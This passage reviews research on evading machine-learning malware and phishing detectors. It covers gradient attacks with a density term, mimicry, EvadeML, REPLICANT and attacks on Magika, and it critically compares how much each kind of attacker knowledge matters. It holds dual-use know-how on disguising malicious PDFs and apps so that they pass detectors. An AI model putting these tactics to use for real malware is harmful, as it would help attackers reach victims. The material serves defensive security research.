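To find the lowest score, the attacker uses the gradient, ∇g, which measures how steeply the score rises as each feature increases. She takes a small step in the opposite direction, recalculates the gradient there and repeats. If a step goes over the budget, she moves back to the nearest point within it. She stops when another step would hardly lower the score. PDF keyword counts are whole numbers, so for PDFs she adds one keyword at a time, choosing the one that best matches the direction opposite the gradient.

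For a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, g(x) = w · x + b, and the gradient is just the list of weights:

∇g(x) = w

The weights don't change as the attacker adds keywords, so the best keyword to add stays the same. She keeps adding the one with the most negative weight until she reaches a limit on its count or uses up her budget.

An RBF SVM scores a file by comparing it with examples from its training data:

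g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each xᵢ is a training example, and yᵢ is +1 if the example is malicious and −1 if it is harmless. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, and many of the αᵢ are zero. The exponential measures similarity. It equals 1 if the file's features are identical to the example's, and falls towards zero as they move apart. The designer chooses γ, which determines how quickly it falls. The gradient is

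∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

When the attacker steps against this gradient, each malicious example pushes her file away and each harmless one pulls it closer. Nearby examples have the most influence, but an example has none when her file matches it exactly. Unlike in the linear case, the best keyword to add can change with every step. She can recalculate it each time, so she doesn't have to invert the classifier's transformation.

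### When the score is flat

This method fails if the score is almost the same in every direction. Suppose a detector counts only pages, and has learned from a malicious file with no pages and a harmless one with six. Both examples have a weight of 1, and b is 0.1, so the detector treats a file unlike either of them as malicious. The attacker has a malicious file with one page and can add up to five more. The table gives the score for two values of γ:

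| Pages | Score, γ = 0.1 | Score, γ = 10 | Score, γ = 10, with density term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.64 |
| 4 | −0.37 | 0.10 | −0.72 |
| 5 | −0.72 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 6 | −0.87 | −0.90 | −1.90 |

With γ = 0.1, every added page lowers the score, and the file passes once it has four pages. With γ = 10, the examples influence only files very close to them. Adding a second page lowers the score by about 0.00005, so the attacker gives up, even though a file with six pages would pass easily.

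Biggio and colleagues solve this by adding a term to the attacker's objective that rewards her for being close to known harmless files. Instead of g(x), she minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n harmless examples and estimates how densely harmless files cluster around x. h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets how much weight the density gets relative to the score. The last column of the table uses λ = 1 and h = 10. The single harmless file now affects the objective from five pages away, so the objective falls with every page, leading the attacker to six pages. The negative values in that column only guide her search. Her file passes when its actual score drops below zero, which here happens at the last step.

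A limited-knowledge (LK) attacker has a second reason to use the density term. Her surrogate was trained on a limited number of files, and in areas without any, its scores may not match the target's. The target may therefore still detect a file that the surrogate scores low. Near known harmless files, the two classifiers are more likely to agree because both were trained on similar examples.

The density term usually makes the attacker's path longer, so she may need more changes to reach the same score. It can also steer her away from an unusual file that would have evaded the classifier. Biggio and colleagues illustrated the term's effect with a linear SVM trained on 100 images of handwritten digits. The attacker had perfect knowledge and wanted the SVM to classify a "3" as a "7". Without the density term, the SVM soon did so, though the image barely looked like a "7". With the term, the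 score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The density term needs harmless examples, which the definition of perfect knowledge doesn't include. An attacker with a copy of the model but no harmless files could only use the attack without that term. Šrndić and Laskov later named the method GD-KDE (gradient descent and kernel density estimation) and listed a learned model and a set of harmless samples as its two requirements. The model must also have a gradient, which rules out random forests such as PDFrate's unless the attacker uses a different kind of classifier as a surrogate.

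Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied the flat-score problem from the defender's side. They trained two RBF SVMs, with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000, on a small two-feature dataset, and both classified every test point correctly. Against the first, gradient descent moved two attack points to the boundary. Against the second, the same points moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps to reach it. In tests on handwritten digits and 4,601 emails, a small decrease in γ sharply raised the attack's success rate.

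They concluded that a designer can choose γ so that the classifier resists gradient descent without losing accuracy, but their attacker followed only the score, for at most 30 steps. In the page-counting example, a high γ stops that attacker but not one who uses the density term. Their result may therefore reflect the limits of the search method more than the absence of a disguise.

### Adding keywords to PDF files

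For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 harmless ones from the web. They made five random splits of the files into training and test sets of 500 each. The features were how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, capped at 100. The attacker could only add keywords, as explained earlier, so d_max was the most she could add, and it ranged from 0 to 50.

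The researchers tested linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and neural networks. They set each detector's threshold to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files that got through (the false-negative rate). Each test set had around 250 harmless files, so 0.5% is about one file, and a single odd document could shift the threshold noticeably. Averaging over the five splits reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

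To simulate limited knowledge, the researchers trained each surrogate classifier on 100 files from the test set, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labelled these files with the target's outputs. They repeated this five times for every target and averaged the results. They set the surrogate SVMs to penalise training errors heavily, so that the surrogates would match the target's labels as closely as possible.

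When the perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker tried only to lower the classifier's score, she could evade the linear SVM almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Changing the SVM's regularisation setting, which controls how strongly training penalises errors, made no difference. In most cases she kept adding the same keyword, /Linearized, which marks a PDF arranged for quick viewing over the web and occurs mainly in harmless files. A linear classifier lowers the score by the same amount for each one added, even though no ordinary document needs ten.

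The RBF SVM held out better than the linear one, and the neural networks seemed much more robust than either. Their robustness came from flat scores. Biggio and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer and an output between 0 and 1, and the gradient of such a network contains the factor

g(x) (1 − g(x))

If the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, this factor is about 0.001, and the slope is almost zero. For most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without finding a version that evaded detection.

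The attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than the one with perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues concluded that an attacker can evade popular classifiers with high probability even if she has only a small surrogate dataset on which to train copies of them. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that attacks can transfer between classifiers, at least when both are trained with the same algorithm on different data.

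The effect of the density term depended on the classifier and on what the attacker knew. Against linear SVMs, it made both attackers less successful, because the direct path to evasion already worked and the term lengthened it. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, it helped the PK attacker considerably, but Biggio and colleagues found no significant improvement for the LK attacker. It helped most against the neural networks, which both attackers evaded much more often with the term than without it.

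The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) reports that this attack and its variants have evaded detectors for PDF, Windows, Android and Flash malware. It attributes their success to the density term, which makes a malicious file resemble harmless ones. The 2013 results support that explanation for neural networks, support it only partly for RBF SVMs, and contradict it for linear SVMs.

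The neural networks' apparent strength shows how testing against one attack can mislead a designer. If Biggio and colleagues had stopped after the first round, someone choosing a detector from their results would have picked a neural network. Biggio and Roli draw the same lesson from the SVM that had resisted Šrndić and Laskov's attack. Surviving an attack aimed at a different kind of classifier is weak evidence that a system will withstand one aimed at it.

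Biggio and colleagues also suggested a defence in which the classifier accepts only files very similar to known harmless ones. The attacker would then have to imitate harmless files closely, which may be impossible because her file must still contain a working exploit. They expected this defence to cause more false alarms. It might also do little for a detector that only counts keywords, since reverse mimicry starts from a real harmless document.

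### How limited was the limited knowledge?

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, takes the LK result as evidence that gradient descent can be very effective "even under realistic scenarios". The attacker in the experiment still knew a great deal, although not having the trained model is more realistic than having it.

A random split of the same 1,000 files produced both the attacker's surrogate data and the target's training data, so her files came from the same sources as the target's, in about the same proportions. A real attacker would have to find her own PDFs, and a surrogate trained on them might rank the keywords differently, as the one trained on office mail did with the six-word filter's words. Šrndić and Laskov write that the success of a surrogate attack "critically depends on the quality of the data available to the attacker". Biggio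 and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the model, but not the quality of her data, which was close to ideal throughout.

The surrogate files also came from the test set, which contained the malicious files that the attacker was trying to disguise. Unless the researchers excluded those files, about one in five of them would also have been in the surrogate's training data. This overlap is fairly realistic, because a real attacker has her own malware and can train on it.

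The target had labelled all 100 of the attacker's files, which amounts to 100 queries. That is far fewer than the 3,000 or more that Lowd and Meek's spammer needed, and the files were ordinary documents that would hardly look like probing. Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels, so the queries did not matter much. The two sets of labels were nearly the same because the target had classified almost all the test files correctly. Feedback would probably help more against a detector that makes many mistakes, because a surrogate trained on true labels would not learn those mistakes.

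The attacker also knew the exact features. The researchers had extracted the keyword list from the target's training set, which she was assumed not to have. If she had extracted her own list from her 100 files, she might have missed some of the target's keywords and included others that the target ignored. Each ignored keyword would have used up part of her budget without lowering the score.

With these features and a sample like this, it isn't surprising that 100 files were enough against a linear SVM. The attacker only needed to find one or two keywords that are common in harmless files and rare in malicious ones, not an accurate copy of about 100 weights, and /Linearized would stand out even in a small sample. A large budget also hides differences between the attackers. Once each could add 20 or 30 keywords, nearly every file would have passed even if the choice of keywords was somewhat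 worse, so differences are easiest to see at the smallest budgets.

The attacker also knew the type of classifier. She attacked a target SVM using a surrogate SVM with the same kind of kernel but different settings. The experiment did not include an attacker who had to guess whether the target was a linear SVM, an RBF SVM or a neural network. The density results suggest that this guess would have mattered, because an attacker who assumed a linear model would have left out the density term that she needed against a neural network.

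Both attackers worked on lists of keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to turn such a list back into a file, for example by inserting comments to raise the /Comment count or adding pages to raise the /PageLayout count. They don't report building the modified files and checking that the malicious code still ran. They note that adding content to a PDF can change several features at once, but in the experiment the attacker could raise each count separately. A new page, for example, adds other keywords, some of which might raise the score. For features that are harder to control, they proposed that the attacker change the real file at every step and measure its features again before choosing the next change.

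## Which kind of knowledge helps the attacker most?

Biggio and colleagues' two attackers both knew the detector's features and worked on lists of keyword counts instead of real files. In a test published in 2014, Šrndić and Laskov sent real malicious PDFs to the online detector PDFrate and varied how much the attacker knew about its training data and algorithm. They concluded that the features are the most valuable thing for an attacker to know, followed by the training data. Their results support ranking the training data above the algorithm, but they did not vary knowledge of the features, so they could not test whether it matters most.

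### Eight scenarios

Šrndić and Laskov divide a classifier into its feature set (F), its training data (T) and its algorithm with the algorithm's settings (C). The attacker's knowledge of each is either high or low, which makes eight scenarios. Each scenario is named with the letters of the components the attacker knows well. In FT, for example, he knows the features and the training data but not the algorithm, and in O he knows little about anything.

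The notation has no letter for the trained parameters or for feedback from the classifier. An attacker who knows the features (F), training data (T) and classification algorithm (C) can still train a near copy. PDFrate shows users the percentage of its trees that voted "malicious", which reveals more than a yes or no would. But the attack is meant to go unnoticed, so the attacker prepares each file offline and submits only the finished version.

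The line between high and low knowledge is loose. Knowledge of a component counts as high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, even if it is incomplete. This is a reasonable way to sort attackers, but it makes it awkward to ask which component helps most, because the rating already depends on how much the knowledge helps.

Šrndić and Laskov tested only F, FC, FT and FTC, the four scenarios in which the attacker knows the features. An attacker who doesn't know the features would have to work them out from the classifier's output, or measure how changes to the file itself affect its score. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for doing either, and left the other four scenarios to future work.

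### What the attacker had

Smutz and Stavrou had described 135 of PDFrate's 202 features in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to extract these, then ran test files through the online service and refined the code until its output was consistent with what PDFrate displayed. Their attacker gets no feedback during the attack, but he had already used PDFrate's output to help learn the features. He could change 68 of these features.

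PDFrate's designers had trained it on 10,000 public files from the Contagio collection and had published a list of the files' digital fingerprints, so Šrndić and Laskov could rebuild the whole set except for one malicious file. To simulate an attacker without this data, they collected a surrogate set of the same size. Its malicious files came from March 2012 uploads to VirusTotal, an online virus scanner, and its harmless files came from Google searches.

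An attacker who knows the algorithm trains a random forest with the same software and settings as PDFrate. One who doesn't trains an SVM with an RBF kernel, an unrelated kind of classifier.

The attacker could use the mimicry attack described earlier, in which he picks the best of 30 disguised files with his local classifier. He could also use GD-KDE, the gradient attack with the density term, but only where his local classifier was an SVM.

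The 100 malicious files in the test came from PDFrate's own training set, which made the attack harder because PDFrate had already learned from them. Before the attack, PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. These are the median scores afterwards:

| Scenario | Training files | Local classifier | Mimicry | GD-KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Surrogate | SVM | 42% | 34% |
| FC | Surrogate | Random forest | 37% | – |
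| FT | Real | SVM | Not stated | 29% |
| FTC | Real | Random forest | 28% | – |

At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed after every attack except mimicry in scenario F. The attacker with the most knowledge did only 6 points better than the one who knew just the features and used GD-KDE.

### What the wrong training data costs

The attacker estimated his success much less accurately without the real training data. In FC, his local random forest gave the finished mimicry files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. In FTC, the local forest gave them 29% and PDFrate gave them 28%.

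Part of the gap in FC probably comes from choosing the best of 30 files. The attacker picks the file that the local classifier scores as most harmless, and because that classifier was trained on the wrong data, this will often be a file it wrongly scores as harmless. In FTC, the copy was accurate even though it lacked 67 of PDFrate's features and its trees came from a different random draw, so keeping those features and the random draw secret did little to protect PDFrate.

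The surrogate SVM was a poor copy of the target. It correctly classified 99.5% of files in tests on the surrogate set but only 61% of files in the real training set, where guessing would have got about half right. An attacker without the real data has no way to discover this gap. The surrogate also classified more than a quarter of the attack files as harmless before the attacker had changed them.

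Even so, GD-KDE with this SVM lowered PDFrate's median score to 34%. The density term, which is meant to guard against a misleading surrogate, may explain part of this. GD-KDE also changed many features, about 45 in almost every file when run with the real training data, so the attacker didn't need to know exactly which ones mattered.

### Does the ranking hold?

Mimicry is the only method that Šrndić and Laskov used in all four scenarios. With it, finding out the algorithm lowered the median score from 42% to 37%, and then getting the real training data lowered it to 28%. On these figures, the training data helped the attacker more than the algorithm did.

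The choice of method mattered about as much. In scenario F, switching from mimicry to GD-KDE lowered the median by 8 points without any new knowledge. An attacker who knows the algorithm need not do worse than one who doesn't, even though the table gives a median of 37% in FC and 34% in F. The FC attacker could ignore what he knows about the random forest, train an SVM and run GD-KDE. If every attacker uses the best method open to him, the median is 34% in F, at most 34% in FC, 29% in FT and 28% in FTC. Having the data therefore lowers the median by up to 6 points, while knowing the algorithm lowers it by only 1 point for an attacker who already has the data.

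This supports the view that knowing the data helps the attacker more than knowing the algorithm, with some reservations. In the mimicry attack, the local classifier only chooses among finished files. Nobody searched the random forest for weak points, so the experiment may understate how much knowing the algorithm helps. The F attacker also had some help from the real training data, because an SVM needs features on a common scale and the researchers calculated that scale from the real training set in every scenario.

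How much the real data helps the attacker also depends on what other data the attacker can collect. Biggio and colleagues' surrogate files came from the same pool as the real ones, and using them made the attack only slightly less effective. Here, the surrogate and real sets were so different that a classifier trained on one did badly on the other.

No such comparison exists for the features, because all four attackers had the same 135. Šrndić and Laskov point to the fall in scores from about 100% to about a third, which the attacker achieved with "no further knowledge of the system". But he also had 10,000 PDFs of his own and a way to insert text that PDF readers skip, so he might have achieved part of that fall without the feature list. Maiorca and colleagues' reverse mimicry had evaded PDFrate without one. A tester could measure how much the features help by giving some attackers all 135,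 others 50, and others none.

The ranking spread anyway. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues cited it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* for the claim that knowledge of the features contributes most to an attack's success. Their own study comes closer to testing this. They attacked Google Chrome's phishing filter, which runs on the user's computer, so anyone can reverse-engineer it.

The filter is a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. Each rule has a weight W, and all but the first, which is a constant, combine one to four features of the web page:

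L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × (product of the values of rule i's features)

score = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

The filter treats a page as harmless if the score is below 0.5, which means L is below zero. Liang and colleagues read all the weights from the running program's memory, but Google had stored the features only as hashes, scrambled strings that nobody can directly turn back into the original text.

One rule has a weight of −1.27 and two features. Suppose a phishing page has an L of 1.0. If the attacker adds both features at full value, L falls to −0.27 and the score to 0.43, so the page passes. An attacker who has only the hashes doesn't know what to add.

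Liang and colleagues hashed text from public collections and looked for matches. They identified 815 of the 1,009 features within 12 hours, which let them fully recover 84.8% of the rules. They then added or removed features on 100 real phishing pages, and every page got past the filter.

Here, an attacker had the algorithm and the weights but still needed the names of the features. This is better evidence for the importance of features than the PDFrate experiment provides, but it is incomplete because he also had a working copy of the filter. He could have changed pages at random and watched the score, and the study does not show how well that would have worked.

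### Evasion by trial and error

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked PDF detectors in this way. Their program, EvadeML, uses genetic programming, a search method that imitates evolution. It treats a malicious PDF as a tree of objects and produces 48 variants of it. Each object has a one-in-ten chance of mutating, in which case EvadeML deletes it, replaces it with an object from a harmless PDF, or inserts such an object after it.

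The target classifier then scores the variants. A sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a PDF reader, opens them to check that they still try to contact the same internet addresses as the original. Each variant gets a fitness value, which for PDFrate is

fitness = 0.5 − score

or the lowest possible value if the malicious behaviour is gone. In one example, the original file scored 0.998, so its fitness was −0.498. After EvadeML inserted several pages from a harmless document, the file had 70 fonts instead of none and scored 0.43. Its fitness was then 0.07, and any positive value means that the file has evaded the detector.

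If no variant succeeds, EvadeML selects the fittest ones and changes them again, for up to 20 generations. It replaces broken variants with the original or with a good earlier variant. It also saves the sequences of changes that worked or came closest, and tries them on other files.

Xu and colleagues tested EvadeML on PDFrate and on Hidost, the RBF SVM detector that Šrndić and Laskov had presented in 2013 and failed to evade. Hidost checks which of 6,087 paths exist in a PDF's object tree, such as the path from the root to the list of pages. The researchers selected 500 malicious files that both detectors caught. For each detector, EvadeML found a working, undetected version of every file.

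#### What EvadeML knew

The attacker in EvadeML has no access to the classifier's training data, algorithm or weights, but she needs its exact score for every variant and must know the threshold. She also has a rough idea of the features. Xu and colleagues assumed she would know that both detectors look at a file's object structure, which is why EvadeML rearranges objects and leaves the JavaScript code alone.

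The attacker also needs harmless PDFs, but very few. Xu and colleagues collected 179 and took objects only from the three that the target classifier scored as most harmless. She must also be able to test whether a variant is still malicious.

The researchers ran the attack on the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built with the 135 known features, because they didn't want to flood the online service with malware. They also assumed that the classifier's operator does not respond to the attacker's submissions. That assumption is safe if the attacker has her own copy of the detector, but not if she uses a public website.

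#### How many queries it spent

Xu and colleagues do not report the total number of queries. With 48 variants in each of 20 generations, EvadeML could submit up to 960 variants of a file in one round. The researchers ran four rounds against PDFrate and two against Hidost, and each later round included only the files that had failed in earlier rounds.

The running times allow a rough estimate of how many queries EvadeML made. The sandbox could test about 1,000 variants an hour. The search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate, enough time for about 270 variants, and 5 minutes against Hidost, enough for about 80. If EvadeML scored each variant once, it made at most about 135,000 queries to evade PDFrate with all 500 files.

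The number of changes needed varied widely. Inserting a single page let 155 of the files evade PDFrate, while the longest sequence that EvadeML found had 354 changes. The averages would probably be higher for a more varied collection, because all 500 files exploited one of two old flaws in Adobe's PDF reader and EvadeML could reuse changes that had already worked.

#### Feedback in place of features

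EvadeML did better than Šrndić and Laskov's attackers who had the feature list, but this does not show that feedback helps an attacker more than knowing the features. EvadeML could delete objects as well as add them. It was even able to lower PDFrate's count of JavaScript keywords, because Adobe's reader runs the code without the keyword. Šrndić and Laskov could only raise that count. The studies also used different malicious files, and one attacked the online service while the other attacked a copy.

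Both sets of results depend on a threshold of 50%. According to Xu and colleagues, PDFrate's designers claimed that any threshold from 20% to 80% would give about the same accuracy. At 20%, PDFrate would have caught at least half of Šrndić and Laskov's files in every scenario, since the lowest median score was 28%. It would also have caught some of EvadeML's files, because EvadeML stopped as soon as a file scored below 50%, though EvadeML could have kept searching with a lower target.

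Xu and colleagues also ran each detector on the files that EvadeML had made to evade the other. For 388 of the 500 malicious files (77.6%), the versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, even though the attacker had never queried PDFrate or used its features, data or weights. This makes it doubtful that knowing the target's features helps the attacker most.

Only two of the 500 files made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost. Adding 67 pages to a one-page document greatly changes PDFrate's page count, but it leaves Hidost's feature for the path to the list of pages unchanged, because that path already existed. Changes to the set of paths, however, tend to alter PDFrate's counts and positions too. An attacker who works on the wrong features may therefore succeed nearly always or almost never, depending on how those features overlap with the ones the target classifier uses.

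### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments describe the attacker's knowledge in more detail, and their results differ on how much it matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file. Magika helps decide which specialised scanner examines a file, so a PDF that it misidentifies may go to a scanner not designed for PDFs. Magika does not detect malware itself.

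Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail ran the same version. An attacker with the weights could make Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing ten bytes or fewer. Nasr and colleagues also disguised a malicious PDF this way, removed its file extension and sent it through Gmail to their own account, and it was delivered.

The next experiment covered the case where Google keeps the weights secret. The attacker still knew the network's design and training code, and could train a substitute on similar files. The substitute differed from the target only in its random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time.

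This attacker knew more than Biggio and colleagues' limited-knowledge attacker, but fell much further behind the attacker who had the weights. The likely reason is the limit on changes. An attacker who can alter dozens of features only needs to know roughly what harmless files look like. An attacker who can change only ten bytes has to find the particular weak points of one network, and another network with different random weights may not have them.

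The attacker without the weights could make up for some of his missing knowledge with computing power. When Nasr and colleagues had him train more substitute models and look for changes that fooled all of them at once, his results approached those of the attacker with the weights. They tested this on 1,130 files of 113 types, most of which would not have been typical malware, so the percentages measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how much malware would reach an inbox.

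*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the scenarios that Šrndić and Laskov had to leave out. It attacks Android malware detectors, and the attacker learns only whether the target labels an app malicious or harmless. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on different data, then trains a program against it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). At each step, the program either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the malware to see if it passes. The attacker then uses the trained program on the real target, with at most 20 queries per app.

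The researchers combined seven kinds of classifier, three feature sets and two training years, which makes 42 detectors. Pairing every surrogate with every target gave 1,764 combinations. In 42 of these, the "matched" ones, the surrogate had the same kind of classifier, feature set and training year as the target, but different training data. Šrndić and Laskov would have called this scenario FC. All the attacks in the table chose from the same pieces of code:

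| How the attacker chooses code to add | Success, matched | Success, all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT's trained program | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Whatever lowers the surrogate's score most (APG) | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| At random | 62.6% | 59.4% |

An attacker who picked code at random got past the detector in 59.4% of cases, so much of the success in every row comes from adding harmless code and having 20 tries. A matching surrogate raised REPLICANT's success rate by 18 points and that of the attack that follows the surrogate's score by 12 or 13. REPLICANT also needed fewer queries in the matched combinations, averaging 3.6 per app compared with 7.4 overall.

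In two-thirds of all combinations, the surrogate had a different feature set from the target. REPLICANT averaged 78.8% overall, so it must have succeeded at least 68% of the time in those combinations, even if it never failed in the others. An attacker can therefore do well without knowing the target's features if he gets a few yes-or-no answers. But these feature sets overlap a good deal (one is a subset of another), so the attacker always knew some of the target's features. The test also left out any malware that at least one of the classifiers had missed before the attack.

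Šrndić and Laskov thought that a detector with hand-picked features could be protected only by hiding most of the information about those features. McFadden and colleagues found that changing a detector can protect it better than hiding it. After they retrained detectors on many disguised apps, attackers with full access succeeded less than 17% of the time. The attacker who saw only labels had done far better against ordinary detectors, although the two tests covered different periods. The protection weakened when attackers used pieces of code that the defender had not trained on, and Smutz and Stavrou's retrained detector had a similar weakness.

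## How did the list turn into perfect, limited and zero knowledge?

By 2014, researchers had described attackers using a five-item list, the letters F, T and C, and the names perfect and limited knowledge. Later papers kept the names, added a third, zero knowledge, and began to write each attacker as a row of symbols, one for each part of the classifier. The definitions also changed, so an attacker with perfect knowledge in a 2013 paper lacks something that one in a 2017 paper has.

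### From a list to a row of symbols

Biggio, Ariu and colleagues used an early version of the notation in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013). They studied clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled examples into groups, such as malware samples into families. The attacker adds her own samples to spoil the groups or to hide inside one. She may know the data D, the features, the clustering algorithm f and the algorithm's starting settings.

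Each complete description of the system is a point θ in a set Θ. The attacker may not be sure which θ is the right one, so Biggio and colleagues gave her a probability distribution μ over Θ. Her best attack is the set of samples A′ that maximises

E[ g(A′; θ) ], with θ drawn from μ

where g measures how close she gets to her goal. With perfect knowledge, she puts all the probability on a single point, θ₀ = (D, f, …).

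The same idea works for evasion. Suppose a spammer can add two words to the message "cheap mortgage". She thinks there is a 70% chance that "meeting" and "thesis" will get it past the six-word filter, and a 30% chance that only "meeting" and "regards" will, so she adds "meeting" and "thesis". The clustering paper measures uncertainty by the entropy of μ, which is higher when she spreads her probability more evenly over the possible filters.

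Feedback was already missing from this version. A clustering program has no later stage in which it labels new files, so the attacker has nothing to query. Perfect knowledge now included the data, which is natural for clustering because the result is a grouping of that data.

An evasion attacker who has a filter's weights can plan her whole attack, but a poisoner also needs to know how much mail the filter learned from. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages, 20 of which contain "meeting", and 1,000 legitimate messages, 100 of which do. The weight of "meeting" is log(0.02/0.1), or −1.6. To raise it to −0.8, a poisoner has to get about 26 more spam messages containing the word into the training data. If the filter had learned from ten times as much mail in the same proportions, the weight would be the same, but she would need about 260.

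Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, applied the scheme to programs that choose which features a classifier will use. By adding less than 5% of poisoned examples to the training data, they could reduce one popular method, LASSO, to almost random choices. They wrote their two attackers as

θ_PK = (D, X, h, L)

θ_LK = (D̂, X, h, L)

where h is the selection algorithm and L the criterion it optimises. The hat on D means that the attacker has surrogate data in place of the real data. In this notation the attacker no longer has a probability distribution. A hat marks a part that she knows only through a substitute, but it gives no indication of how good the substitute is.

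### Five attackers on one Android detector

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) used the notation to order evasion attacks by what the attacker knows. They attacked Drebin, a malware detector that runs on Android phones. Drebin checks an app for many strings, such as a request for permission to send text messages, and a linear SVM adds up the weights of those present. In their vector θ = (D, X, f), f is the trained classifier.

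| Attacker | Knowledge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | | Sends the malware unchanged |
| Obfuscation | | Runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code |
| Mimicry | (D̂, X) | Makes the malware resemble harmless apps |
| Limited knowledge | (D̂, X, f̂) | Trains a surrogate SVM and attacks it |
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f) | Uses the real weights |

The mimicry attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm, so she estimates the weight of each feature separately:

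ŵ = P(feature | malware) − P(feature | harmless)

If a string occurs in 10% of the malware and 60% of the harmless apps that a mimicry attacker has collected, she estimates its weight as −0.5 and adds it before a string with a weight of −0.2. An attacker with limited knowledge trains an SVM, which sets all the weights together. If two strings with these frequencies always occur in the same apps, the mimicry attacker gives each a weight of −0.5, while an SVM would divide the weight between them. The mimicry attacker would therefore overestimate the effect of adding both.

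Demontis and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who knows more about the system can estimate the classifier more reliably and evade it with fewer changes. They thought a real attacker was unlikely to obtain the trained weights, but used that case to find the most damage an attack could do.

The zero-effort and obfuscation attackers have the same empty vector, although the first does nothing and the second rewrites much of the app. That difference belongs under the attacker's capability. Demontis and colleagues mention that an attacker may also learn from the classifier's decisions, but their vector has no entry for this.

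### Surrogate data and surrogate learners

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, gave the trained parameters an entry of their own. Their vector is θ = (D, X, M, w), where M is the learning algorithm. They put a hat on any part that the attacker knows only to a limited extent, and they distinguish two kinds of limited knowledge:

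- with surrogate data (LK-SD), θ = (D̂, X, M, ŵ)
- with a surrogate learner (LK-SL), θ = (D, X, M̂, ŵ)

An LK-SD attacker knows how the owner trained the classifier but has to collect her own data, like the attacker who copied the six-word filter using her office mail. An LK-SL attacker has the owner's training data, perhaps because it came from a public collection, but doesn't know the algorithm, so she trains some other kind of classifier.

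In both cases the attacker has to estimate w. If she uses a surrogate learner, her estimate ŵ may be a different kind of object from w. For example, a linear filter has one weight per word, while an RBF SVM has one per training example.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also count an attacker as LK-SL if she knows the algorithm but cannot work out the best attack against it, and so attacks an easier model. PDFrate's random forest is one such algorithm, because it has no gradient. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* recommends optimising the attack on a surrogate with a smoother score, then testing the result on the target. A hat on M can therefore mean either that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or that she knows it but has chosen to attack a different one.

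The same two kinds of limited knowledge appear in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, a 2017 study of evasion by Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues. The target was FlashBuster, a detector for Flash files that they had built. It counts 14 kinds of structural element, such as frames and fonts, and the uses of 4,724 built-in programming classes and methods.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli wrote the vector as θ = (D, X, f, w), with f for the learning algorithm and w for its parameters. These are the tuples side by side:

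| Source | Perfect knowledge | Limited, surrogate data | Limited, surrogate learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | (D, X, h, L) | (D̂, X, h, L) | – |
| Demontis and colleagues | (D, X, f) | (D̂, X, f̂) | – |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | (D, X, M, w) | (D̂, X, M, ŵ) | (D, X, M̂, ŵ) |
| Maiorca and colleagues (Flash) | (D, X, L, f) | (D̂, X, L, f̂) | (D, X, L̂, f̂) |
| Biggio and Roli | (D, X, f, w) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |

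The same letter can mean different things in different rows. In the Android and Flash studies, f is the trained classifier, so an attacker with f̂ may still know the algorithm fully. In *Wild Patterns*, f is the algorithm, and f̂ normally means that the attacker doesn't know it. L is the selection criterion in the paper by Xiao and colleagues and the learning algorithm in the Flash study.

Biggio and Roli's surrogate-learner attacker also lacks the real data, so she knows less than Muñoz-González and colleagues' attacker of the same name. In the PDFrate test, an attacker who didn't know the algorithm and used the gradient attack lowered the median score by 5 more points if she had the real data.

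### The third tier

Some researchers had claimed that an attacker can succeed without any substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the data, as long as she can query the classifier and see its labels or scores. Biggio and Roli made this the zero-knowledge tier, but argued that such an attacker still knows what the classifier is for and needs some idea of which changes could affect its output. For example, adding code that never runs won't affect a malware detector that runs each program and watches what it does, so the attacker has to know, or find out, that the detector looks at behaviour.

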